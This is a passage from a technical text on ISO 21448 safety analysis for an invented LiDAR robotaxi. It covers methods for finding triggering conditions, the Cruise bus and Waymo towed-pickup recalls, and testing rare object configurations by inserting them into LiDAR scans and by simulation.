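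Chandorkar and colleagues think that the detectors memorise typical shapes and point densities from their training data. The size effect in CrashD is consistent with this, but their experiments measure failures and do not directly show what the networks have memorised. The alterations were also unlike natural variation, because most exploited detailed knowledge of the detector. Those made without such knowledge typically caused losses of less than 3%. The large losses show that some shapes close to ordinary ones cause detectors to fail, but not how often a vehicle would encounter them.

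*OBJVANISH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested six LiDAR detectors on simulated pedestrians in three scenes. The detectors found 76% to 96% of pedestrians without added objects, but only 10% to 38% of those combined with other objects. Both results came from the same simulation, so its artificial look cannot easily explain the difference. People in cities often carry, push and wear things, so a developer should measure this effect on real pedestrians before claiming that the detector finds them reliably.

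Li and colleagues then searched for combinations that detectors miss. That search belongs to security, because ISO 21448 leaves deliberate attacks to the security standards. If a removal worker happens to carry a load that hides his outline from the detector, the failure falls under ISO 21448, but it is an attack if someone built the load for that purpose.

The separation makes sense because the two arguments treat probability differently. The robotaxi's allowance of one miss per thousand encounters is based on the car meeting a rare configuration once every 10,000 hours. But an attacker can place the same object on the same street every day, and nobody could predict that from records of past traffic.

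## Finding the conditions that trigger failures

"Occlusion" and "unusual pose" are too broad to test or to design against. A safety case needs conditions as specific as "van on its side across the lane, roof towards the robotaxi, first visible at 40 m". Clause 7 of ISO 21448 covers the search for such conditions. In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's summary, engineers first identify functional insufficiencies and the triggering conditions that activate them. They then evaluate how the system responds and how likely the resulting hazards are. If the risk exceeds the acceptance criteria, they have to change the system.

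Engineers can start from a known weakness, such as low recall on vehicles in odd poses, and ask what would trigger it on the street. Possible triggers include a crash, a gale, or a car carried nose-up on a recovery lorry. Engineers can also start from a scenario, such as a road just after a crash, and ask what could go wrong there. The robotaxi might miss the van or brake for drifting smoke. Starting from weaknesses is quicker but mostly finds new instances of known failures. Starting from scenarios can reveal unsuspected failures, but the team also works through many scenes that the robotaxi would handle well.

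Either way, the list of conditions soon grows long. Czarnecki and Kuwajima sort the conditions by whether they change the data that reach the driving system and whether they change the harm that wrong behaviour would do. The van's presence changes both, its colour changes only the data, and road friction changes only the harm. Engineers can ignore conditions that change neither.

A condition that makes the detector miss a few frames may be harmless. Czarnecki and Kuwajima simulated a complete driving system approaching a stationary car and deleted its detections of that car for a number of consecutive frames at the worst possible moment. None of 100 runs ended in a collision with 23 deleted frames, but 17 did with 24 and all did with 27. Their simpler mathematical model had guaranteed safety only up to 16 frames, mainly because it assumed that the vehicle accelerates as hard as it can while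 the car is undetected. For that vehicle and approach, low sun that causes ten missed frames is a nuisance, while a pose that causes 27 is a triggering condition. The system would tolerate fewer missed frames for a van that the tracker had never picked up.

### Working through the sensors with guide words

Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) is an old method from the process industry. Engineers combine guide words such as "no", "more" and "part of" with each parameter of a system and ask what each combination could mean. CV-HAZOP applies the method to cameras in five steps. Experts model the system, divide it into locations (such as the light source, object and optics), choose parameters that describe each location, choose the guide words, and look for a meaning and a consequence for every combination.

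Zendel, Huemer and colleagues, in *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis*, extended this to LiDAR. They added the laser emitter as a location, along with parameters for how the sensor combines single measurements into one point cloud. Five experts produced 136 LiDAR entries, including these:

| Location | Guide word | Parameter | Effect on the LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light sources | More | Intensity | A bright source saturates the sensor |
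| Emitter | Less | Beam | Widely spaced beams miss important details |
| Object | No | Reflectance | A very dark object returns no signal |
| Object | More | Transparency | The LiDAR measures the scenery behind the object |
| Object | Where else | Reflectance | Copies of a retroreflector appear around it |

Each entry is linked to a camera hazard from an earlier list, so a developer can look up conditions that may degrade both sensors together. Zendel and colleagues looked for such cases in A2D2, a public dataset from Audi. Image classifiers picked out 3,455 of about 41,000 frames in which the camera seemed to have a problem, and annotators then checked the LiDAR data in those frames. After removing the classifiers' false alarms, the counts were:

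| Camera problem | Frames | LiDAR unaffected | Slightly degraded | Strongly degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 2,690 | 2,462 | 224 | 4 |
| Particles, such as spray or fog | 623 | 197 | 245 | 181 |
| Underexposure | 94 | 42 | 38 | 14 |

Spray and fog strongly degraded the LiDAR data in 29% of the frames in which they disturbed the camera. Spray on wet motorways often left gaps where there should have been road and vehicles. Much of the overexposure was bright sky, where a LiDAR has nothing to measure, so the much smaller effect found for overexposure is weak evidence of how well a LiDAR would measure a van with the sun directly behind it. The search started from camera problems, so it could not find frames in which only the LiDAR failed.

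Laboratory tests can correct the assumptions behind an entry. For example, one entry concerns objects closer than the sensor's minimum working distance. The manual for the LiDAR that Zendel and colleagues tested gave this distance as 1 m, but they found significant errors up to 2.2 m.

Guide words are good at exposing problems with light, surfaces and optics, but they help less with the van on its side, which reflects laser light like any other van. One of the image classifiers was designed to flag unusual members of a class, but Zendel and colleagues left it out because A2D2 contains no examples that are unusual in both the images and the point clouds. A developer can fill this gap by adding parameters for the object. For the invented robotaxi, applying "reverse" to heading suggests a vehicle towed backwards, applying "other than" to pose suggests the van on its side, and applying "part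 of" to shape suggests a long vehicle with one end out of sight. The experts still have to work out what the planner would do in each case.

### Starting from the scenario

In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023) give a worked example of an analysis that starts from the scenario, using the emergency brake of a robot vehicle with four LiDARs. They begin with a deliberately simple ODD, a dry one-way road in clear weather with a stationary object in the vehicle's path. They then add potential triggering conditions from a database, based partly on an annex of ISO 21448, that runs from broad categories such as weather down to entries such as heavy snow. For each condition, engineers discuss its effect on sensing, the perception algorithms, the decision and the brakes.

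Heavy snow may reduce the LiDAR's range so much that the vehicle detects an object too late to brake in time. In dense fog, the LiDAR may register the droplets as an object, so the vehicle brakes unnecessarily. In heavy rain, the vehicle may hit an object even if the LiDAR works perfectly, because the road is slippery.

The rain case is easy to check. The vehicle drives at 50 km/h, like the invented robotaxi, but its designers assume a slower response (ρ = 1 s), possible acceleration of 2 m/s² during that second, and braking at 5 m/s². The formula for the minimum distance gives

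$$d = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a\rho)^2}{2b} = 13.9 + 1.0 + 25.2 \approx 40\ \text{m}.$$

If the wet road limits braking to 3 m/s², the same formula gives 57 m. A vehicle that starts to respond at 40 m would then be too late even with a perfect detector. The slippery road therefore belongs in the analysis, although Czarnecki and Kuwajima would not call it a triggering condition because they reserve the term for conditions that change the system's input.

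Expósito Jiménez and colleagues add only one condition at a time in their first iteration to identify the cause of each hazard. This is a sensible start, but it cannot reveal failures that occur only when two conditions are present together. ISO 21448 also recommends a version of failure mode and effects analysis, a method that lists the ways each component can fail and the effects of each failure. Adee (2023), in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, criticises this method for the same limitation.

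### Working back from the missing brake command

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the commands that a controller gives or withholds. Adee reproduces an example from ISO 21448 in which a motorway pilot gives no brake command although a collision is imminent. Engineers trace the missing command to the controller having wrong information about an obstacle's position, speed or direction, then ask what could make that information wrong. The example lists a blocked or badly mounted sensor and a message delayed on a busy data connection as possible causes.

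STPA covers everything between the sensor and the brakes, so engineers who use it are less likely to overlook errors in prediction or planning. It is weaker at identifying the specific conditions that trigger a failure. The conditions in the example come from the vehicle's own equipment, and the method does little to help engineers get from "wrong information about an obstacle" to "pickup towed backwards". Adee also objects that STPA cannot represent chance, although the same rain conditions may cause a missed detection one day and not the next.

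Cause trees, an adaptation of fault trees, break a hazardous event down into its causes, and those into their own causes. According to Adee, they inherit three assumptions from fault trees: a cause always produces its effect, each event either happens or doesn't, and the basic events are independent. None of these assumptions holds in traffic. Suppose that spray and a reflective road surface are each present 5% of the time, and that the detector fails only when both are. A tree that treats them as independent would put the failure rate at 0.25%. But rain causes both, so they may occur together nearly 5% of the time, which is nearly 20 times the tree's estimate.

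Czarnecki and Kuwajima's version of the tree avoids some of these problems because its nodes are patterns of errors over time, so a single missed frame and a two-second miss are separate events. However, the backward analysis stops at the neural network, so it can show that 24 missed frames are dangerous but not which objects cause them.

They argue that clause 7 may require something "neither feasible nor necessary" at this point. A detector may miss a vehicle because of the background, or because of noise that nobody can describe. To prove that one condition caused the miss, engineers would need a second image that differed only in that condition, and they often cannot make one. The proposed alternative is to test each vehicle type, pose and weather condition separately and weight the results by how common each category is.

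This argument is convincing about proof of cause, but it still depends on somebody choosing the right categories. The hypothetical robotaxi meets ten ordinary stopped cars an hour and one object in a rare configuration every 10,000 hours, or one in 100,000 approaches. A random sample of 10,000 approaches has a 90% chance of containing no such object, so the measured miss rate could be very low even if the detector missed every overturned van. To test these vans separately, the team must first suspect that they matter, which amounts to identifying a potential triggering condition. Czarnecki and Kuwajima accept that lists of known conditions can guide the choice of categories, so in practice they disagree with the standard less than it first appears.

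### Letting recorded misses suggest conditions

The methods so far depend on what experts can imagine. Adee's thesis combines expert knowledge with recorded data in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes. With traffic density *T*, occlusion *O* and a missed vehicle *M*, the network represents

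$$P(T, O, M) = P(T)\,P(O \mid T)\,P(M \mid O, T).$$

Experts draw the network's arrows, and the probabilities come from labelled recordings. Unlike an ordinary cause tree, the network can represent causes that influence each other and causes that make a miss more likely but not certain.

Adee applied this to a LiDAR system that detects vehicles. The first network linked missed vehicles to occlusion, reflection, weather and truncation (part of the vehicle lying outside the sensor's view). Adee mapped the miss rate across a grid under each condition, and measured how strongly the condition *c* and the misses went together:

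$$\mathrm{PMI} = \log_2 \frac{P(\text{miss} \mid c)}{P(\text{miss})}.$$

For example, if the overall miss rate is 5% and occlusion raises it to 20%, this value is 2. It is zero if the condition makes no difference.

Adee then used hypothesis tests to pick out scenes that the first list might not explain, and looked for further causes in them. One illustration shows two possible explanations, cars loaded on a trailer and mistakes in the labels. Some apparent misses are therefore errors by the annotators. As a result of the search, Adee added traffic density to the network as a new triggering condition and analysed occlusion again with it included.

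That second analysis matters because dense traffic also causes occlusion. Suppose a detector has hypothetical miss rates of 20% for partly hidden vehicles and 5% for fully visible ones, at any traffic density.

| | Share of vehicles partly hidden | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 20% | 8% |
| Dense traffic | 60% | 14% |

A detector may miss more vehicles in dense traffic only because more of them are hidden. An engineer can check this by comparing the miss rates for fully visible vehicles in light and dense traffic. If the rates still differ, traffic density has an effect of its own, perhaps because the detector merges neighbouring vehicles into one box.

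Data-driven discovery works best for common conditions, and Adee lists rare events among its limitations. Suppose an analyst tests 1,000 candidate conditions and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm. The misses observed under a condition must then have a probability below 5 × 10⁻⁵ of arising by chance. If the detector usually misses 5% of vehicles for an entire encounter, three misses in three encounters have a probability of 0.05³, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁴, which is too high. Four misses in four encounters would be enough, but the hypothetical robotaxi could take far more than 40,000 hours to encounter the same kind of rare object four times. Counting frames instead of encounters would be quicker, but frames of the same object are not independent.

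For rare configurations, a developer therefore still relies mainly on experts, and on investigating single incidents thoroughly.

### The bus and the towed pickup

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise vehicle in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated city bus. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), filed with the US road safety agency NHTSA, lists three conditions that together could cause this error. The system first perceived both sections of the bus. The bus then moved so that its rear section completely hid the front one. Within a few seconds, the bus slowed down close to the Cruise vehicle.

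The bus had been pulling out from a stop into the vehicle's lane. After the front section disappeared from view, the software kept predicting that the front was moving forward and that the rear section would follow. The vehicle therefore braked too late, although the rear section was visibly slowing directly ahead of it. Cruise updated its software two days later and recalled all 300 systems that had used the affected versions.

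On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) explains that the pickup's front axle, now at the rear, was steered to one side, so the pickup travelled at a constant angle instead of directly behind the truck. The tow truck was in the central turning lane, and part of the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. A Waymo vehicle approaching from behind in that lane struck the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo vehicle struck the same pickup.

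Both contacts happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. Waymo's blog post *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes them to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the truck and the pickup, which led Waymo's software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. The company began distributing a fix on 20 December and had updated its whole fleet by 12 January. The recall covered 444 vehicles.

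The table describes both cases in ISO's terms, alongside the invented robotaxi for comparison. Neither company used these terms, and both left the field for the defect's cause blank, so the insufficiencies column is inferred from their descriptions.

| Case | Functional insufficiency | Triggering condition | Output error | Hazardous behaviour | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, bus | Prediction relied on a section of the bus that was no longer visible | Rear section hides the front, then the bus slows nearby within seconds | Bus predicted to keep moving forward | Vehicle brakes too late | Software update |
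| Waymo, pickup | Prediction did not suit a towed vehicle that fails to follow its tow truck | Pickup towed backwards at a lasting angle, partly in the next lane | Wrong future path for the pickup | Vehicle drives into the pickup | Software update |
| Invented robotaxi, van | Detector trained on almost no overturned vehicles | Van on its side in the lane | No box | Vehicle holds 50 km/h | Not yet chosen |

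The pickup also shows a problem with estimating risk from the average rate of encounters. An unusual object may stay on the road for some time, and every vehicle in a fleet runs much the same software, so if one vehicle fails, the next to arrive will probably fail too. The two collisions came from a single triggering condition, and a developer who treated them as independent would misjudge how such failures cluster.

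### Whether an analysis of the detector would have been enough

An analysis confined to the detector would probably have missed the bus failure. The vehicle perceived the rear section, which it was about to hit. The front section was fully hidden, and most benchmarks do not count objects that return no data. A test of single frames could therefore have given the detector a perfect score up to the collision. The failure also depended on the order of events, since the software first had to perceive the front section and then lose sight of it. A list of static conditions such as "articulated bus" and "partly hidden" leaves out that order.

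It is less clear whether analysing the detector would have exposed the problem with the pickup. An engineer looking for unusual poses could well have listed "vehicle towed backwards", and a test might have revealed a wrong heading. Waymo did not report whether the detected heading was right. But even a perfect box does not show whether the pickup will drive the way it faces, swing in behind the tow truck, or keep moving while straddling two lanes. The engineer might have identified the pose and then dismissed it as harmless because the box was correct.

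Prediction needs its own definition of error, because there is no true future to compare with when the prediction is made. Czarnecki and Kuwajima suggest that a prediction should reflect the range of plausible futures, and that leaving out a likely one is an error. By this standard, the Cruise software made an error once it no longer allowed for the bus slowing down. Engineers could look for similar errors by checking which likely movements the prediction leaves out for each object the planner depends on.

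They can also calculate how long a wrong prediction is tolerable. Suppose the invented robotaxi follows a bus at 8 m/s with a gap of 10 m, and the bus starts braking at 2 m/s². If the robotaxi begins to brake at 6 m/s² after *T* seconds, the smallest gap in metres is

$$g_{\min} = 10 - 1.5\,T^2,$$

which reaches zero at *T* = 2.6 seconds. Half a second of this is the robotaxi's normal delay, so it can rely on a wrong prediction for about 2.1 seconds. If the software continued to trust the hidden front section for three seconds, the robotaxi would hit the bus. Removing the memory altogether would be a poor remedy, because it also helps the robotaxi to keep track of a pedestrian who has walked behind a lorry. A more targeted requirement would be that new measurements of the visible part override older information about the hidden part.

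Later recalls also involve more than detection. In May 2024, a Waymo vehicle hit a wooden utility pole to which its perception system had assigned a low damage score, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024). Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes vehicles that may slow down but not stop after detecting a potentially impassable flooded lane on a faster road. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes vehicles driving at speed into motorway construction zones. The company attributes this to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the zone, or both.

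The manufacturers did not attribute the problem in any of these recalls solely to an object that the detector missed, although the descriptions are their own and these few recalls are not a representative sample of failures. A developer who analyses only the detector is likely to overlook hazards like those in the recalls, so the search for triggering conditions should also cover the tracker, the prediction and the planner.

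### Judging whether the list is finished

A reviewer can test whether a list of triggering conditions is traceable by following it in both directions. From any row, the reviewer should be able to find the hazardous behaviour the condition leads to, the component and software version concerned, the test that confirmed the condition, and the measure that deals with it. The reviewer should also be able to take a random sample of recorded misses and find a row for each. The second check is harder to pass because a team can document every row perfectly and still have no row for a tenth of its misses.

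The developer's list should also have separate rows for causes with different remedies. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers to how the system detected the object "or" how it responded. That may be enough detail for a recall notice, but the list needs one row for chains the detector missed and another for chains it detected but the planner didn't avoid, because a better detector would prevent only the first kind of collision.

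Combined conditions are harder to check because there are so many of them. A list of 40 conditions yields 780 pairs and 91,390 groups of four. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes a method that samples such combinations systematically, but experts must still choose the parameters.

The utility pole suggests a way to narrow the search. Waymo reported that a collision was possible only if four things were true:

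- The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the vehicle's intended path.
- There was nothing else nearby that the vehicle would have avoided.

Apart from the pole's position in the path, each condition removed something that might have kept the vehicle away from it. Engineers can therefore start with a hazard, list everything that would normally prevent it, and look for situations where all of these protections are missing. That way they examine far fewer than 91,390 combinations and find the dangerous ones first. For the invented robotaxi, a van on its side may make the LiDAR detector fail while low sun disables the camera and a nearby metal barrier interferes with the radar. The team should list that combination even if the robotaxi copes with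 each condition separately.

No list of triggering conditions is ever demonstrably complete. Adee points out that ISO 21448 recommends several methods but gives no argument that they are exhaustive. The developer therefore needs a stopping rule, and should write it down before the search begins, since otherwise the project deadline will tend to decide. For the invented robotaxi, the rule might be:

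- Every combination in the guide-word analysis has an entry or a recorded reason for having none.
- Every hazardous miss in the last 100,000 km of supervised driving corresponds to a row.
- Two successive reviews by people who did not write the list have added no condition that could injure someone.

Meeting this rule shows that the search was thorough by a stated standard, but the developer still has to estimate separately how much remains undiscovered.

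The rule should also specify when to reopen the search. One reason is a new place. Adee cites Volvo's system for detecting large animals, which failed on Australian kangaroos because of the way they move. Another is a new kind of road user, as electric scooters were a few years ago. The most frequent reason is new software. The behaviour behind the bus collision entered Cruise's software with a release on 12 January 2023, 70 days before the crash, so even a complete list from the previous year would not have included it.

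## Testing rare object configurations

Each entry on the list of triggering conditions needs a test. Hoss and colleagues adopt a definition in which a test has four parts: a scenario, a reference (the true state of the scene), a metric and a criterion. For the van on its side in the invented robotaxi's lane, the reference is the van's surveyed position, the metric is the distance at which the detector first produces a usable box, and the criterion is 23 m. The scenario is the hardest part to obtain because hardly any recordings contain an overturned van, so the developer has to find, stage or create one.

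### Five sources of test cases

| Source | Strength | Weakness | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet logs | Real objects, sensors and streets | Few examples, and almost none that the fleet failed to notice | To learn which configurations occur |
| Test track | Real sensors on a vehicle that really brakes | Slow, with few objects and backgrounds | For the most dangerous configurations, and to check the simulations |
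| 3-D models inserted into recorded scans | Thousands of variations on real streets | Simulated laser echoes from the object | To vary shape, pose, distance and occlusion |
| Full simulation | Control over everything, including how other road users react | No real sensor data at all | To test the whole vehicle in dangerous sequences |
| Scenes rebuilt or generated by learned models | Close copies of real streets | Doubtful far from the recorded data | To rerun a recorded incident with changes |

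A fleet that drives five million hours a year would meet about 500 objects in rare configurations. If one in fifty were an overturned vehicle, the logs would contain ten. Software can search for these rare objects by flagging hard braking, disagreements between camera and LiDAR, or images that match a phrase such as "overturned van". Late detections are especially useful. If the robotaxi first outputs a box for a stationary van at 18 m, the software can trace the van's position back through the recording and save every frame from 40 m onwards. But none of these flags would catch a van in the next lane that every sensor missed and the robotaxi drove past. People could watch randomly chosen recordings to look for such cases, but at one encounter in 10,000 hours they would rarely find any.

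On a track, the developer can lay a real van on its side and drive the robotaxi towards it. Hoss and colleagues consider real-world tests crucial for perception because sensors interact with their surroundings in ways that are hard to simulate. However, track tests cover few objects and scenes. A team with two scrap vans learns only how the detector handles those two vans against that track's scenery.

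The other sources replace part or all of the real world with software. A sensible rule is to simulate only what is needed to answer the question. Insertion is enough to find out whether the detector recognises a shape, but the developer needs a full simulation to find out whether a cyclist swerving around the van would end up in front of the robotaxi.

### Inserting an object into a recorded scan

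*MultiTest* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that inserts cars into LiDAR scans and the matching camera images. The tool first chooses a car's shape and pose. For the shapes, Gao and colleagues took 3,483 car models from ShapeNet, a public collection, and kept 1,674 after discarding broken files and vehicles uncommon on the road, such as racing cars. To find room for a car, the tool uses a neural network to identify the road points in the scan, since fitting a flat plane would also include pavements. It rejects any position where the car would collide with an object already in the scene.

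MultiTest describes a pose by a position and a heading. *LiDAR-EDIT* (2024), which inserts objects collected from real scans, also lets the user choose only a position on the ground and a heading. A developer would have to extend both tools to test a van on its side, and also put back the unusual vehicles that MultiTest leaves out.

A tilted object also has to rest plausibly on the road. LiDAR-EDIT aligns the object's lowest point with the nearest ground point, which works for a car on its wheels. But if a van is lying on its side and the wing mirror on that side sticks out 20 cm, this rule leaves the body 20 cm above the road. The developer could avoid this by letting the van fall and settle in a physics simulator.

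The software then casts rays. For each laser beam with origin *o* and direction *d*, it finds the nearest point where the line

$$p(t) = o + t\,d, \qquad t > 0,$$

meets the surface of the model. The beams must match those of the LiDAR that recorded the scene. Their origin has to move as well, because the robotaxi travels 1.4 m during a sweep of a tenth of a second. With a single origin for the whole sweep, the van could be more than a metre out of place relative to the street, unless the recording already corrects for the vehicle's motion.

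To remove hidden points, the software compares *t* with the distance *r* that the LiDAR recorded along the same beam (taking *d* to have length one). If *t* is smaller, the van blocks the beam and the new point replaces the recorded one. If *r* is smaller, something stands in front of the van and the recorded point stays. *Real3D-Aug* (2022) reports that an early method for enlarging training sets pasted objects into scans without considering visibility. About 250 of the robotaxi's laser beams would hit the van at 40 m, so a van pasted this way could have up to about 250 points of road and buildings showing through it.

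*SHIFT3D* (Chen and Chen, 2023) saves time by recalculating only the beams that pass within 7 m of the inserted object's centre. The calculation starts from recorded points, so it leaves out beams that went into open sky and returned no point. A tool for tall objects should also take beam directions from the sensor's specification, because otherwise the part of the object that stands against the sky will be missing.

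Each LiDAR point usually also has an intensity, the strength of the echo, and many detectors use it. For a matt surface wider than the beam, the returned power is roughly

$$P \propto \frac{\rho \cos\alpha}{R^2},$$

where ρ is the share of light that the surface reflects, α is the angle at which the beam deviates from hitting it squarely, and *R* is the distance. By this formula, a black van that reflects 5% of the light returns as weak an echo at 40 m as a white van that reflects 80% returns at 160 m. If the echo is too weak, the sensor records nothing.

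Insertion methods often simplify this step. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) inserts one to four unfamiliar objects within 50 m of the sensor and fits their points to the scan pattern. It gives the points a temporary intensity of zero because the 3-D models contain no intensity data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2022) adjusts the intensities to match the distribution in the target dataset. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) argues that simply adding an object's points to a scan leaves a mismatch in intensity around the object. A detector might then respond to the mismatch rather than the object's shape.

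Dropouts, the beams that return nothing, are also hard to model. Gao and colleagues add random errors to the points and remove a small share at random, but real dropouts depend on the surface's material and the angle at which the beam hits it. In *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift*, Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues (2023) found few points around the wheels of real race cars, because dark tyres reflect little light and many beams hit them at a shallow angle. An overturned van's wheels and underside may face the robotaxi, and random dropouts would then leave points on the simulated van where a real one would have gaps.

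Finally, the developer should compare inserted objects with real scans. One way is to take a recording of an ordinary upright van and replace the van with a 3-D model of the same type. The new van covers nearly the same beams, so the software has to invent very little background. If the detector's confidence changes much, the insertion method is probably the cause. This test only validates the method for upright vans, so the developer still needs some scans from the track of a van on its side.

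### Full simulation and rebuilt scenes

Patel and Jung (2024), in *Simulation-Based Performance Evaluation of 3D Object Detection Methods with Deep Learning*, used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, for a SOTIF scenario on a multi-lane highway. A vehicle follows a car travelling at 90 km/h. The car changes lanes to overtake another travelling at 60 km/h, and the following vehicle has to detect the slower car and brake. Patel and Jung simulated this under 21 conditions: seven kinds of weather, each at noon, sunset and night. They kept every fifth LiDAR frame, 547 in total, and used 492 of them to test detectors trained on KITTI.

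Patel and Jung tested six detectors with one software toolkit and measured APs between 71 and 88 for cars of moderate difficulty at an overlap of 0.7. With another toolkit, three detectors found only 29% to 37% of the cars, even at the easier overlap of 0.5. SECOND was tested with both toolkits and had an AP of 77 with the first and a recall of 37% with the second. A detector's AP cannot be much higher than its highest recall, so the two evaluations must have differed, perhaps in which cars were counted. Patel and Jung do not reconcile the results.

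Such a small set supports only modest claims. It has about 26 frames for each weather condition, or 13 seconds of driving. Every frame comes from the same manoeuvre, and the other cars are light-coloured Dodge Chargers. A safety case could therefore count the 547 frames as at most 21 independent tests, one for each approach to the slow car. A detector that missed the car throughout one approach in ten would still have an 11% chance of passing all 21.

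The study shows that detectors trained on real scans can run on data from this simulator, and a set of this size can expose gross mistakes, such as an error in converting coordinates. But Patel and Jung don't report results by weather, so the study can't show whether rain made detection worse. A reviewer should also ask whether the rain affected the simulated LiDAR at all, since a simulator can draw rain in camera images without changing any laser points.

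Artists made CARLA's streets. *LiDARsim* (2020) argues that artist-made worlds lack variety and that their simplified physics ignores material reflectivity and beam angle, so it builds its scenes from real scans. *UniSim* (2023) rebuilds scenes with a learned model. In tests with a vehicle detector, UniSim's LiDAR data came closer to real data than LiDARsim's, especially when the predicted boxes had to fit tightly.

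Other learned models generate LiDAR data directly from a description of a scene. Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Zero Domain Gap*, caution that these models often give the user less control and may not work well in new environments. This is a serious limitation for rare configurations, because a model trained on almost no overturned vans has little basis for generating a realistic one, and an unrealistic one may still look convincing.

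### Measuring the gap between simulated and real sensors

A developer can compare the points themselves, the detector's results, or the vehicle's decisions. Degenstein, Spengler and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations Based on Point Density*, compare points. They parked a vehicle with a 128-beam LiDAR in an open area, had a pedestrian and a car move away from it at walking pace, and counted the points on each at every distance. They then repeated both runs in CARLA. Their similarity score is

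$$\mathrm{DSS} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|s_i - r_i|}{r_i}\right),$$

where *s<sub>i</sub>* and *r<sub>i</sub>* are the average numbers of simulated and real points on the object within each one-metre band of distance, and *N* is the number of bands.

| Simulated LiDAR | Pedestrian | Car |
|---|---|---|
| 128 evenly spaced beams, from the data sheet | 0.213 | 0.267 |
| 104 evenly spaced beams near the horizon | 0.558 | 0.656 |
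| 128 beams at their true angles | 0.559 | 0.709 |

Even the best configuration was off by an average of 29% for the car and 44% for the pedestrian. The data-sheet version did badly because CARLA spreads the beams evenly, about 0.3 degrees apart, while the real sensor has most of them near the horizon, 0.1 degrees apart. A van on its side, 2 m high and 40 m away, would get about 9 rows of points from the simulated sensor and about 28 from the real one. A detector might miss the simulated van even though it would detect a real one. At close range, the simulated car had too many points, so a test there might be too easy.

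These scores come from one run per case and measure point density, not detection. They also weight every metre equally, up to 250 m. For the robotaxi, the developer should calculate the score separately for the stretch between 40 m and 23 m, where the detector has to find the van.

To compare detection on real and simulated data, Huch and colleagues recorded autonomous race cars on a track in Las Vegas and replayed the laps in a simulator. Both datasets contained the same cars in the same positions, and each had about 6,000 scans. The table shows the AP of PointRCNN, a LiDAR detector, at an overlap of 0.7, averaged over five training runs.

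| | Tested on real scans | Tested on simulated scans |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on real scans | 52.0 | 62.5 |
| Trained on simulated scans | 38.2 | 96.8 |

Most research on this gap concerns the bottom row, because researchers want to train on cheap simulated data. For example, *High-Fidelity Digital Twins for Bridging the Sim2Real Gap in LiDAR-Based ITS Perception* (2025) reproduces a site's buildings, trees, traffic and sensor positions to create training data for a 3-D detector. A developer who trained and tested on the same simulated site could get a score like the 96.8, but it would be very weak evidence of how well the detector works on real roads.

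The top row matters more for a safety case, because the detector trained on real scans did better in simulation than on real scans. Huch and colleagues attribute this to the simulated cars having more points and less noise, particularly at long range. A robotaxi's detector could therefore pass a simulated test because the van was clearer in simulation than it would be to a real LiDAR. Faulty labels may explain some of the difference, though. In some frames the labelled boxes did not line up with the real cars, in one case by about 0.8 m. That offset alone reduces the overlap to about 0.72, so even a perfectly placed box would barely pass the threshold of 0.7.

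When Huch and colleagues added random distance errors of about 2 cm to the simulated training scans, the AP on real scans rose from 38.2 to 41.6. Removing a random 20% of the points slightly lowered AP, but the thinned scans were more realistic than the originals according to the Chamfer distance, a common measure of how closely two sets of points match. A developer should therefore check how the detector responds before relying on such a measure. *Comprehensive Assessment of LiDAR Evaluation Metrics* (2025) adds that a virtual test environment should closely represent the vehicle's ODD. A simulation that matches race cars on an oval track has not yet met this standard for vans on city streets.

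Manivasagam and colleagues rebuilt recorded scenes, simulated the LiDAR data, and ran the same driving software on the real and simulated versions. They then compared the detected objects, predicted paths and planned routes for the same moments. Motion blur and multiple echoes from one pulse, which standard simulators often leave out, had a strong effect on the results. Detection precision and recall were weak indicators of how much the planned routes would differ.

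The robotaxi's developer can do the same with rare objects by staging some configurations on the track and simulating exactly those. Suppose 40 such pairs give these invented results:

| | Found in simulation | Missed in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Found on the track | 30 | 1 |
| Missed on the track | 5 | 4 |

The simulation matches the track result in 34 of 40 cases (85%). But it reproduces only four of the nine real misses, so most of the failures that matter to the safety case would not show up in simulation. Anyone claiming that the simulation is credible should therefore report how many real misses it reproduces, as well as the overall agreement.

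### Choosing from 192,000 combinations

Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, describe three levels of detail for scenarios. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "van on its side". A logical scenario gives ranges for its parameters, and a concrete scenario gives each parameter a single value. Suppose the robotaxi's developer chooses 20 object types, 8 tilts, 12 headings, 5 distances at which the object becomes visible, 5 levels of occlusion and 4 weather states. The number of concrete scenarios is

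$$20 \times 8 \times 12 \times 5 \times 5 \times 4 = 192{,}000.$$

A track team that managed 20 approaches a day would need 9,600 days to complete 192,000 approaches. Insertion is much faster. At 12 frames per approach, the detector would process 2.3 million frames in 32 hours, running at 20 frames a second. But each combination would appear against only one background.

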